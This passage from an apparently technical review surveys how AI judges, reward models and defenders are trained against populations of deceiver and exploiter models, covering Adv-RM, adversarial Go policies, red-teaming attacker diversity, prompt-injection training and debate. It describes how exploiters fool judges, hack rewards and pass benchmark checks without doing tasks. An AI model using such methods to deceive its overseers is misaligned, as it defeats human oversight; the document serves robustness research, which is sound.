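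AlphaStar's thresholds don't carry over to a league for judges. Two equally good StarCraft players each win about half their games, so a 70% win rate shows clear superiority. A contest between a judge and a deceiver has no such natural midpoint, and a deceiver that gets 10% of its lies past a judge could already be a serious problem. In the two-style game, no deceiver can get more than 30% of its lies past a judge that checks, so under the 70% rule every exploiter of that judge would run until its time limit. A developer would have to choose a lower threshold or stop when the exploiter no longer improves.

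A judge is in some ways easier to train than a StarCraft player. StarCraft opponents react to each other, so an agent has to play a new game each time it trains against an old opponent. A deceiver that writes its whole answer in one go doesn't react to the verdict, so the judge can train on stored answers. But the judge may memorize them, and $x_d$ would then look high even though the deceiver could still fool the judge on a new question. Step 6 therefore needs answers that the judge hasn't seen. If the deceiver can reply to the judge's objections, as in a debate, stored text is not enough.

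A league for judges also needs honest answers, which have no counterpart in AlphaStar's league. Without them, the judge could beat every deceiver by rejecting everything, and every weight $(1-x_d)^2$ would be zero. Kim and Lee's verifier avoids this by training on the outputs of both an honest and a sneaky model, with labels for whether each answer is correct.

Even with honest answers in the mixture, PFSP may lead the judge to reject too much, because it concentrates on the lies that look most like correct answers. The fixed ratio in step 2 limits this, since a larger share of lies would increase the reward for rejecting. The developer could also draw more correct answers from the writers whom the judge wrongly rejects most often.

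### When resets don't work

A reset is useful only if the exploiter can catch up with the main agent in the time allowed. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the AlphaStar league with much less computing power. Exploiters that were reset to the imitation model on a shortened schedule remained too weak to challenge the main agent, and the problem got worse as the main agent improved. The paper also notes that AlphaStar's own main exploiters rarely caught up later in training.

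The TStarBot-X researchers tried letting each new exploiter inherit the weights of the most successful earlier one. When the training periods were too short, this filled the league with strong exploiters that used similar strategies. They compromised by having each exploiter inherit from an earlier one that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, or return to its initial model if there is none. They also started some exploiters from models fine-tuned on one human strategy each, such as an early attack with workers. For a judge, the equivalent might be a deceiver that has already learned to invent citations.

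Exploiters that all start from the same language model may also keep finding the same tricks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a small language model against several judges and tried to predict which of each judge's flaws it would exploit. The judge's error rate on each flaw predicted this well (AUC 0.937), but a score that also included how often the starting model already produced each pattern did better (0.974). Four further runs blocked one pattern with a rule. The combined score correctly predicted in advance which pattern would prevail in three of those runs, while the error rate alone did so in none.

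Resetting exploiters to the same base model should therefore still uncover new tricks, because once the judge learns to catch the most tempting one, training should push the next exploiter toward another. But a flaw that the base model almost never finds could stay hidden however often the developer resets it. Starting the exploiters from different models might help, but may not. In *Alpha-Kitten*, after self-play, agents that had first imitated six different teachers lost to agents that had imitated six versions of a single algorithm. The agents copied those teachers rather than competing against them, so the result is only a mild warning for a league of deceivers.

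### How close published work comes

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a judge of truth in a full league with both main and league exploiters. The nearest attempt is *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026). In its training game, one model, the Hacker, learns to exploit a reward, and another, the Auditor, learns to detect the exploits. The Auditor trains on both the Hacker's current outputs and a buffer of past ones, with priority based on the Auditor's confidence.

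The paper calls this a form of fictitious play, but the prioritized sampling makes it closer to PFSP. When the buffer is full, the researchers delete the examples that the Auditor now identifies easily. PFSP also rarely samples opponents that the agent beats easily, but it keeps them in the pool in case the agent starts losing to them again. If the Auditor forgot how to identify a deleted exploit, nothing in the buffer would reveal it. The method also has only one Hacker, with no separate exploiters to search for weaknesses that the Hacker misses.

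Other projects share fewer parts of the design. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector of false statements against a single evolving generator. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) evolves a population of attackers, but they try to make another language model produce harmful text, and nothing in the game learns to judge whether an answer is true. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a collection of different defenders, whereas a judge needs variety among the attackers.

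## Do exploiters run out of weaknesses to find?

A league makes sense only if the judge becomes harder to exploit as more exploiters join the pool. In the closest experiment on a trained judge, the exploiter stopped succeeding after two rounds, but in Go, new exploiters were still beating a program after nine rounds. An exploiter can also fail because it searched badly, so its failure doesn't prove that the weaknesses are gone.

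### An exploiter for reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained exploiters against reward models that score how much people would like an answer. Nobody can look up the true quality of a piece of advice, so the researchers used a second reward model in place of ground-truth labels. Each round of their method, Adv-RM, works like this:

1. An ordinary language model answers a set of prompts. The target's average score for its answers to a prompt becomes the threshold for that prompt.
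2. The exploiter trains by reinforcement learning to write answers that beat the threshold but get a very low score from the second model.
3. The researchers keep the answers that beat the threshold and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
4. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer and label the ordinary one as better.
5. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data and train a new reward model from scratch, which becomes the next target.

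For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the exploiter's reward is

$$\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score and $T$ is the threshold. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$, so the exploiter gains much more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's. With equal weights, it could settle for good answers that the target merely likes a little more. In a simulated test, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgment, the exploiter's success rate was 93% with the full method, 16% with equal weights and zero without the threshold.

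The exploiter also worked on three leading reward models. In 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, human evaluators agreed that the exploiter's answer was worse than the ordinary answer it had outscored. For an ordinary model trained too long against the same reward models, the figures were between 18% and 24%. Each reward model had its own weakness, and exploits for one of the two Nemotron models did not work on the other.

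After two rounds of Adv-RM, the exploiter no longer succeeded. Bukharin and colleagues then trained language models on the hardened judge's scores. These models stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as models trained on an ordinary judge. In the simulated test, their best quality was only slightly higher. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

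Adding more exploits eventually stopped helping. With more than about 1,000, the models trained on the judge got worse. The researchers suspect that the exploits were too similar and the judge overfitted to them, which would be another form of specialization.

Two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Each round added 224 GPU-hours, with 192 spent training the exploiter and 32 retraining the judge.

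### Disagreement in place of labels

In the simulated test, disagreement between reward models had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the exploiter's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore useful as a warning mainly when it is strong.

The bigger risk is that both models make the same mistake. Suppose ten tricks fool the target judge and eight of them also fool the second model. An exploiter that needs the models to disagree can find only the other two. Once the developer patches those, the exploiter finds nothing more, and the judge appears robust even though eight weaknesses remain. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the models overrate. The two models in their simulated test had the same architecture and training data and differed only in random seed, so they probably shared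 many mistakes.

Disagreement can also produce wrong labels. If the second model underrates an unusual but good answer, the method labels it as the worse one, and the target learns the second model's mistake. For two of the three leading reward models, human evaluators did not confirm about a fifth of the supposed exploits, although some of those pairs may have been ties.

A stand-in for the truth can also have weaknesses. The reward model that represented human judgment in the simulated test was one of the three that the exploiter later fooled. Two language models that evaluated the exploits of that reward model put their success rate at 71% and 24%, while people put it at 83%.

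Mistakes shared by both models are probably a bigger problem for a judge of truth than they were in Adv-RM. Many of the exploits that Adv-RM found were obviously bad answers, such as text with nonsense in the middle, which a second model can often reject. A false proof with one subtle error could easily fool both models. When the correct answers are known, a developer should therefore reward the exploiter for any false answer that the target accepts, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky-only attackers. Rewarding disagreement between the models is better suited to questions that nobody can label.

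### One Go program and five exploiters

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters against frozen copies of it. These exploiters lost to human amateurs but reliably led KataGo into serious blunders.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that the exploit produced. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked the newer versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The table gives each exploiter's own training in GPU-days. KataGo did not search ahead in the first row and examined 4,096 positions per move in the others.

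| Target | Exploiter's training (GPU-days) | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | 20 | 99.9% |
| The same network with a rule that blocked the first exploit | 2,223 | 96% |
| KataGo in May 2023, after 5 months of training on exploit positions | 1,155 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after a year of this training | 1,098 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after 1.4 years of it | 293 | 75% |

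The first two exploiters started from random networks, the third from the second exploiter, and the last two from the third. The last four each used between 9% and 13% as much computing power as their targets, including the computing power used by any earlier exploiters they were built on.

After the first fix, the computing power needed to train an exploiter rose a hundredfold, though the second exploiter also had the harder task of beating KataGo when it searched ahead. Wang and colleagues found that the third exploiter needed more computing power for each percentage point of win rate than the second had. They thought much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of computing power. The last two rows don't support this, since those exploiters needed less computing power and won more often. However, Tseng and colleagues suspect the fifth exploiter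 needed so little because of a quicker training schedule and some luck, not because its target was easier to beat.

Each defence worked well against the exploits it had trained on. The exploiter that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version won only 3% against the May 2024 version. The new exploits were mostly variations on the old one. They looked so similar that a person who could counter one could probably counter them all, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one.

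### Nine rounds and a new architecture

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was training on positions from known exploits. The second was closer to a league and ran for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the exploiter and the rest against itself. Its training set kept the data from all earlier rounds, much like a replay buffer.

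With even a little search, the program still usually beat every exploiter from earlier rounds. But the ninth exploiter, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move and 42% when it examined 65,536. Training that exploiter took 26% as much compute as training the program. Over the nine rounds, training the exploiters took 5,114 GPU-days, and the program's defensive training took 282.

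The exploiters in rounds five, six and eight did badly against programs that searched ahead. The ninth exploiter beat the programs from all three rounds, so the earlier exploiters had probably just got stuck. A developer who stopped before training the ninth might have wrongly concluded that the weaknesses had run out. Adv-RM's stopping rule carries the same risk, because it ends training when one kind of exploiter fails.

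The researchers also trained a new exploiter that had never seen the programs from earlier rounds. Its results against the final program depended on how far the program searched:

- At 256 positions per move, it won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days. The original exploiter had taken longer to learn to beat the original KataGo.
- At 4,096 positions, it won only 4% after 1,401 GPU-days and had stopped improving. The original exploiter had won 97% against the original KataGo.

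The nine rounds made the program much harder for a new exploiter to beat when the program had time to search, but apparently no harder when it didn't. They also seem to have weakened its ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against it.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained exploiter still won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues describe a network that mixes the two designs, from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), as more robust but still vulnerable.

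Go programs with different architectures had the same weakness, so two of them could easily agree on a wrong assessment. An exploiter that searches for disagreement, as in methods like Adv-RM, would probably miss the error.

Go should also have been one of the easier cases. The program was far better than any human, its opponent could make only legal moves, and the rules always determined who had won. A judge has to read open-ended text, often from a model about as capable as itself. But a Go exploiter can steer a game over hundreds of moves, while a deceiver that writes a single answer gets only one attempt to mislead the judge.

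### Fewer cheap weaknesses or a better judge?

These results may mean that training against each exploiter fixes one weakness and leaves the judge's general skill unchanged. They could also mean that the gain is that each new weakness is harder to find, and both interpretations can be true.

Suppose a judge has four weaknesses, which take 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-days to find. Each time the developer patches the one that is easiest to find, the next takes ten times as many GPU-days, even if the judge has learned nothing general. Now suppose the judge has a thousand weaknesses that take 10 GPU-days each to find. The developer could patch a hundred of them and the next would still take 10 GPU-days.

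Making exploits harder to find can be enough for practical purposes. A model trains on a judge's scores for a limited number of steps, so if the run ends after 500 steps and the next exploit takes 2,000 to find, that weakness may never matter. But that difficulty gives no protection if the model already knows the exploit. In Go, a human expert learned one by studying the exploiter's games, then used it to beat several programs without a computer's help.

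Tseng and colleagues define a program's robustness as the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it at a chosen rate. For a judge $J$, the equivalent is

$$C_q(J)=\min_{\tau}\big\{\text{compute}(\tau)\;:\; J \text{ accepts at least a share } q \text{ of the lies of } d_\tau\big\}$$

where $\tau$ is a way to train an exploiter and $d_\tau$ is the exploiter it produces. Nobody can try every way, so an experiment can only set an upper limit. An exploit that took 100 GPU-days proves that the cost is at most 100, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the cost is higher.

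Cost alone can't separate a judge with fewer cheap weaknesses from one that checks better. Other measurements can help:

| Measurement | One hole patched, others just as cheap | Cheap holes gone, skill unchanged | Better at checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps a fresh exploiter needs | No change | Rise | Rise |
| Success of exploiters of another kind | No change | Little change | Falls |
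| Accuracy on subtle honest mistakes | No change | No change | Rises |

The exploiter has to start from scratch because one that starts from an old exploit may only need to adjust it. Developers also need several exploiters per judge. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained 15 exploiters against five copies of each kind of agent in two simple games, and the results still varied widely. In one game, agents that had trained against larger groups of opponents generally took longer to exploit. In the other, training against more than two opponents brought no significant improvement. Training against $n$ opponents also took $n+1$ times as much computing power as self-play for the same number of steps.

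### Exploiters of another kind

Testing a hardened judge only against the kind of exploiter it trained on is a poor measure of its general skill. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the Adv-RM researchers did not test their hardened models against standard attacks. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of trained exploiter in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* to fool a top-ranked reward model, though not one that Adv-RM had hardened.

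Tamber and colleagues trained their own reward models to resist some attacks and tested them on others. Each attack edits a bad answer, step by step, until the judge prefers it to a good one. The table gives the average number of steps, with a failed attack counted as 512. None of the judges had been trained on the swaps in the fourth column.

| Judge's training | Random edits | Swaps chosen using the judge's weights | Swaps proposed by another language model | Ordinary accuracy |
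|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98 | 94 | 49 | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 63.0% |
| Swaps chosen using the judge's weights | 226 | 258 | 76 | 63.2% |
| Four methods combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 62.9% |

After the combined training, the two kinds of attack it had covered took nearly three times as much effort, and the unfamiliar kind took about 70% more. But the unfamiliar attack still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, and the judge's ordinary accuracy did not improve. The judge seems to have fewer easy-to-find weaknesses but much the same general skill.

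An attack budget far below 512 steps would have caused many of these attacks to fail, making the hardened judges look much safer. Kirchner and colleagues' limit of 8,000 steps may have had a similar effect.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that an Auditor trained on exploits in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This is some evidence that the Auditor learned more than individual tricks.

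The best evidence that exploiters run out of weaknesses to find comes from judges that are ordinary programs. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one language model look for ways to pass a task's automatic checks without doing the task, while another patched the checks. After up to ten rounds, they tested the patched checks against stronger attackers that had not taken part in those rounds.

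On KernelBench, where the tasks share one checking program, the success rates of two stronger models fell from 76% and 61% to zero. On Terminal Bench, where the checks differ between tasks, one of these models still succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. When the researchers gave it exploits that other people and models had already found, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

The exploiter in the loop was a weaker model, but unlike the later attackers, it could read the checking program. A judge's exploiter could get a similar advantage by seeing the judge's written reasoning. Patching a program is easier than retraining a judge, because a new rule can block one exploit without changing the other checks. But the KernelBench patches also blocked a legitimate way to load code, which nobody had tested for during the loop.

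## How are different deceivers produced, and do they stay different?

Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models against some attacks, but the models stayed vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind, so it matters how much the deceivers in a pool differ. A developer can vary them by starting from different random seeds or base models, giving them different instructions or rewards, assigning each one a style, or rewarding them for novelty.

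| Method | What it changes | What it leaves the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds | Starting weights and chance events in training | The model, the reward and usually the easiest trick |
| Different base models | Writing habits, knowledge and skill | The reward, and many of the mistakes that models tend to make |
| Different instructions or rewards | What each deceiver tries to do | The model's abilities and habits |
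| Assigned styles | Which kinds of output earn a reward | Anything missing from the list of styles |
| Novelty rewards | How far new outputs must be from old ones | Anything that the measure of novelty misses |

Deceivers that start out different can still become alike, because training pushes each toward whatever works best. Most of the evidence comes from games, simulated robots and red-teaming. In red-teaming, an attacker model tries to make a defender model misbehave, and a third model usually decides whether the attack succeeded. The attacker is like a deceiver and the defender like a judge, except that the defender has to resist harmful or planted instructions, not decide what is true.

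### Different random seeds

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, an early controlled comparison of one adversary with several, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to move while an adversary added small disturbances to their actions. The paper's example is a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north. The robot learns to lean into that wind and may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south.

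Each robot trained against one, three or five adversaries. When there were several, one was picked at random for each episode. The adversaries had the same design and reward, and differed only in their random starting weights and the noise of training. The total amount of training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger group got less practice.

The researchers then tested each robot against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while robots trained with three adversaries did well against almost all of them. A developer who looked only at the final training reward would have missed this difference.

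The robots trained with three adversaries could also have done well because the adversaries were weak, so the researchers tested the robots without any adversary, in simulations with altered friction. The table gives the average reward.

| Robot | No adversary in training | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
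| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Vinitsky and colleagues found that training the Hopper robot against three adversaries worked much better than training it against one, but for the Ant robot three were hardly better. They expected adversaries to become identical when a robot has only one weakness, so the benefit of adding more should depend on how many weaknesses the robot has. For Hopper, the benefit peaked at three adversaries, possibly because each adversary in a larger group got too little training.

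These adversaries all trained against the same robot, so once it could handle one of them, another could do better by pushing in a different direction. Agents that train separately from different seeds have no such incentive to differ. In a cooperative game in *PopGen* (2026), agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. Each separately trained agent settled on one landmark. Across five groups of four agents, a group covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one group all four chose the same landmark.

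Four agents choosing at random would cover about 2.7 landmarks, so the seeds did about as well as drawing lots. If there are $n$ equally likely strategies, the average number of separate runs needed to find them all is

$$n\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

That is about 8 runs for four strategies and 72 for twenty. Real strategies are unlikely to be equally common, and the rare ones would take longer to appear.

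*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) builds a population from agents trained with different seeds and their past checkpoints. But *PopGen* found that in populations of this kind, the checkpoints followed the same conventions as the finished agents and differed only in skill.

A larger population doesn't always help. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) compared populations of up to eight agents in four games. Larger populations produced stronger agents in two games and made no difference in the other two. In Capture the Flag, the agents' rating rose from 751 when they trained only with themselves to 936 in populations of two and 1,042 in populations of four.

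### Different base models

Deceivers built from different base models probably have different tells, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could easily identify which of several chatbots had written a text. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than by chance. This tendency was stronger for more accurate models.

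*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured how often 17 models that answer questions about images went wrong on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families. The paper estimated that all 17 together were worth fewer than three independent models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

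These were honest mistakes, whereas a deceiver may choose a falsehood it would never produce by mistake. But if several deceivers rate the same errors as plausible, a pool of different base models could have many tells but only a few kinds of falsehood. It would still make any one tell less useful to the judge, but it wouldn't prepare the judge for other kinds of error.

Changing the base model can also change the deceiver's strength. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same defender model with either a 7-billion-parameter or a 14-billion-parameter attacker. On one set of attacks, 31.7% succeeded against the defender trained with the smaller attacker, and 21.2% against the one trained with the larger. A fair test of mixed base models would therefore need to compare them with a single base model of similar strength.

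### Why one attacker narrows

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the variety of an attacker's output changes during training. After every iteration, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Another model converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ iterations, the diversity ratio is

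$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Iteration 0 is the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means the attacks are as varied as before training, and a ratio of 0.5 means they are half as far apart on average.

| Training | Ratio after 12 iterations | Ratio after 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Defender also learns | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender also learns, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 |

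After 12 iterations, co-training seemed to preserve most of the attacker's variety. But after 24, the attacks were almost as narrow as with a frozen defender, so updating the defender had only delayed the narrowing.

Each row comes from a single run, and chance made a large difference early on. The first two runs had identical settings for two iterations, yet their ratios differed by 0.16 at that point. Tava (2026) also co-trained three other attackers in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Their ratios after 12 iterations were between 0.70 and 0.76, so 0.891 is unusually high, though the ratio with a frozen defender is still lower than all four. After 24 iterations, the three ratios were between 0.61 and 0.63.

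Tava's proposed cause is that the reward pays only for success. In training, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each request and earns 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The update weights each attack by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attack's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four attacks succeed, each of them gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Four nearly identical successes get as much credit as four different ones, and an original failure gets the same penalty as a failed copy.

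This matters more because some kinds of attack worked better than others. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the later runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. Rewarding the successes presumably makes similar attacks more common in the next batch. By the end, 83% to 88% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks started with the same four words.

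The explanation fits these observations, but Tava didn't test it by changing the reward. The attacks also grew longer, which accounts for part of the fall in the ratio. Still, Juneja and colleagues' deceiver also earns a positive reward only for fooling the judge, not for variety, so its attacks could become less varied for the same reason.

An attacker can become more successful before its attacks become less varied. After eight iterations, at least one of the co-trained attacker's eight attacks succeeded on 92% of requests, while its diversity ratio was 1.105. A developer who wants varied deceivers may benefit from saving copies of the attacker around this stage as well as at the end.

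### Does an opponent that learns prevent narrowing?

A learning defender made a larger difference in another experiment. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, again by a measure based on embeddings.

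The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the attacks by tactic. With a fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 4.6 with self-play and 1.9 without.

Tava's defender may have learned too slowly to have this effect. It received only about 12 gradient steps for every two iterations of the attacker, so a successful attack could keep working for a long time. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods, so this is only one possible explanation.

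Training the defender alongside the attacker isn't enough to keep attacks varied. Liu and colleagues' models normally reasoned in private before acting, and a self-play version without this reasoning produced the least diverse attacks of all. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained both sides, but their attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings. They tried two methods to keep its word choice more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

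Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this narrowness left gaps in the defender's training. After training, attacks from one outside collection still succeeded about a quarter of the time, down from 39%.

### Different instructions and different opponents

Giving an attacker a wider range of subjects doesn't necessarily make its methods more varied. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender started from requests on many subjects but kept turning them into variants of a few themes. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest giving the attacker several different instructions during training, but didn't test this.

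Another option is to change the opponent, which also changes which outputs earn a reward. OpenAI did this in *GPT-Red*, where the attacker's main task is to plant instructions in material that another AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against a population of defenders that were learning at the same time. A round of training works like this:

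1. The training procedure draws a task and a defender.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on that defender, sees how it responds and submits a final attack.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
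5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

If the defenders resist different kinds of attack, no single attack works on all of them, so an attacker does better by probing each one for its own weaknesses. To check whether attackers do this, the researchers trained one against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which the researchers took as evidence that the attacker had tailored them to each defender.

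Differences in defender strength could explain part of this result, because an attack that beats a weak defender may fail against a strong one even if it wasn't tailored to the weak one. It would be clearer evidence of tailoring if, for some pairs of defenders, the attacks that beat either one failed against the other. OpenAI also doesn't report figures for how varied the attacks were with one defender and with many, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

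The finished attacker, GPT-Red, helped train a more robust model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on stronger attacks, unfamiliar datasets and an unfamiliar type of task. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in every test and as many as 89% in one. But training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, and OpenAI didn't report how well a version trained against a single defender would have done with the same amount.

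The equivalent for judges would be to train one deceiver against several judges with different weaknesses. The deceiver would need to see verdicts on its drafts, or have some other clue to which judge it is facing. Otherwise, its best strategy would be whatever fools the most judges on average, and it could return to a narrow range of deceptions.

### Assigning a style to each attacker

A developer can also choose the attackers' styles in advance. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) paired 11 attack styles, such as slang and role play, with 14 categories of harm, giving 154 combinations. They divided the styles among four attackers, all copies of the small language model GPT-2.

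In each training step, an attacker receives one of its styles and a category of harm. Its reward for attack $x$ is

$$p(\text{style}\mid x)\times p(\text{category}\mid x,y)\times r(x,y)$$

averaged over the target's possible responses $y$. Other models estimate the probabilities that the attack has the requested style and that the response belongs to the requested category. The last factor, $r$, measures how harmful the response is. If an attack gets a harm score of 0.9 in the right category but has only a 10% chance of being in the assigned style, it earns less than 0.1.

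Every 400 steps, the researchers reassign the styles. The attackers take turns, and each receives the unassigned style it already produces most often. A replay buffer stores the best attacks for each combination separately, so one successful style can't crowd out the others.

The table shows what share of the 154 combinations each method covered. Plain reinforcement learning rewards only success, while GFlowNets train an attacker to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, so the attacker also produces some less successful ones.

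| Target model | Plain reinforcement learning | GFlowNets | Quality-diversity training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 74% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 80% | 98% |

Before reinforcement learning, the starting attacker's coverage was 60%, 69% and 73% on the three targets. Plain reinforcement learning therefore lowered coverage on all three, though only slightly on Llama. This drop fits Tava's finding that rewarding success alone makes an attacker narrower.

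The number of attackers mattered little. On Gemma, two attackers covered 96% of combinations, and four or eight covered 98%. In a simpler experiment, several attackers without assigned styles still did better than either of the other methods. Adding the separate storage and rewarding attackers for following their assigned styles each improved the results.

A single attack is enough to fill a combination, even if it isn't very harmful, so high coverage doesn't mean that the attackers often succeed in every style. Coverage also depends on how well a language model recognizes styles. When the researchers had another model relabel the attacks, their method still led on a score that combines coverage with harmfulness. But they didn't train any defender on the attacks, so the experiment can't show whether the extra variety makes a defender more robust.

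A list of styles can also prepare a model for the wrong things. Vinitsky and colleagues trained some robots on a hand-picked range of friction and mass instead of using adversaries. This gave the best results for Hopper and Ant, but Half-Cheetah did much worse than when it was trained with no variation. It had learned to do well at low friction by doing worse at everything else. When they chose a better range, the problem went away.

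For a judge, the list should probably include kinds of falsehood as well as styles of writing. One deceiver might specialize in invented citations, another in arithmetic slips and another in omitting a condition that a theorem needs. The honest writers should receive the same style instructions, so that the judge cannot identify deceivers by their style.

### Rewarding novelty

A novelty reward rewards the deceiver for producing outputs that differ from its own earlier ones or those of others, so it doesn't require a list of styles. It needs a measure of difference, though, and a poor measure rewards superficial changes. Tava also measured how many three-word phrases the attacks for a request had in common. By that measure, variety stayed within 4% of its level after the first iteration, while the embedding ratio fell by almost half. A novelty reward based on shared phrases would therefore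 have done little to stop the narrowing.

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks with distant embeddings can still use the same strategy, and that earlier attempts to reward variety in embeddings made attacks less successful. For future work, Bullwinkel and colleagues propose rewarding attacks whose strategies differ from those of earlier attacks.

The developer also has to choose how to combine novelty and success in the deceiver's reward. If the two scores are added, the deceiver can collect reward for strange answers that fool nobody. Multiplying them prevents this, because an answer then has to fool the judge before its novelty counts. Even then, a deceiver could repeat the same false step in new words each time. This may make the judge rely less on wording, but it wouldn't teach the judge about other kinds of false step.

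### Debaters for training a judge

Anthropic's debate agenda calls for a fixed population of debaters, but the experiment in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* trained its judge alongside a single debater model. The judge's gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show what a population would add.

The tests used several debaters, including checkpoints from different stages of training and versions that wrote several arguments and submitted the one a judge found most convincing. These debaters differ mainly in strength. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest debater was stronger, though less so after 50 steps of training. When the two were equally strong, accuracy showed no clear trend as both improved.

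The update proposes a harder test for later work. Researchers would freeze the trained judge, give it a new task with known answers, and train a new debater on that task. Preferably, this debater would share no weights with the original debater. This would be close to testing the judge on a held-out deceiver, although the new debater would still train against the judge.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether a video is a scam. Its training data include debates written by a teacher model, debates written by trained debaters and examples with no debate. The researchers split the training videos in two, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater argue about the other half. This keeps the judge from learning how debaters argue about videos they have already trained on. But both debaters start from the same model and learn from the same collection of arguments,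 so the mixture mainly prepares the judge for the similar debater it will meet in use.

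## How can one measure the useful variety in a pool of deceivers?

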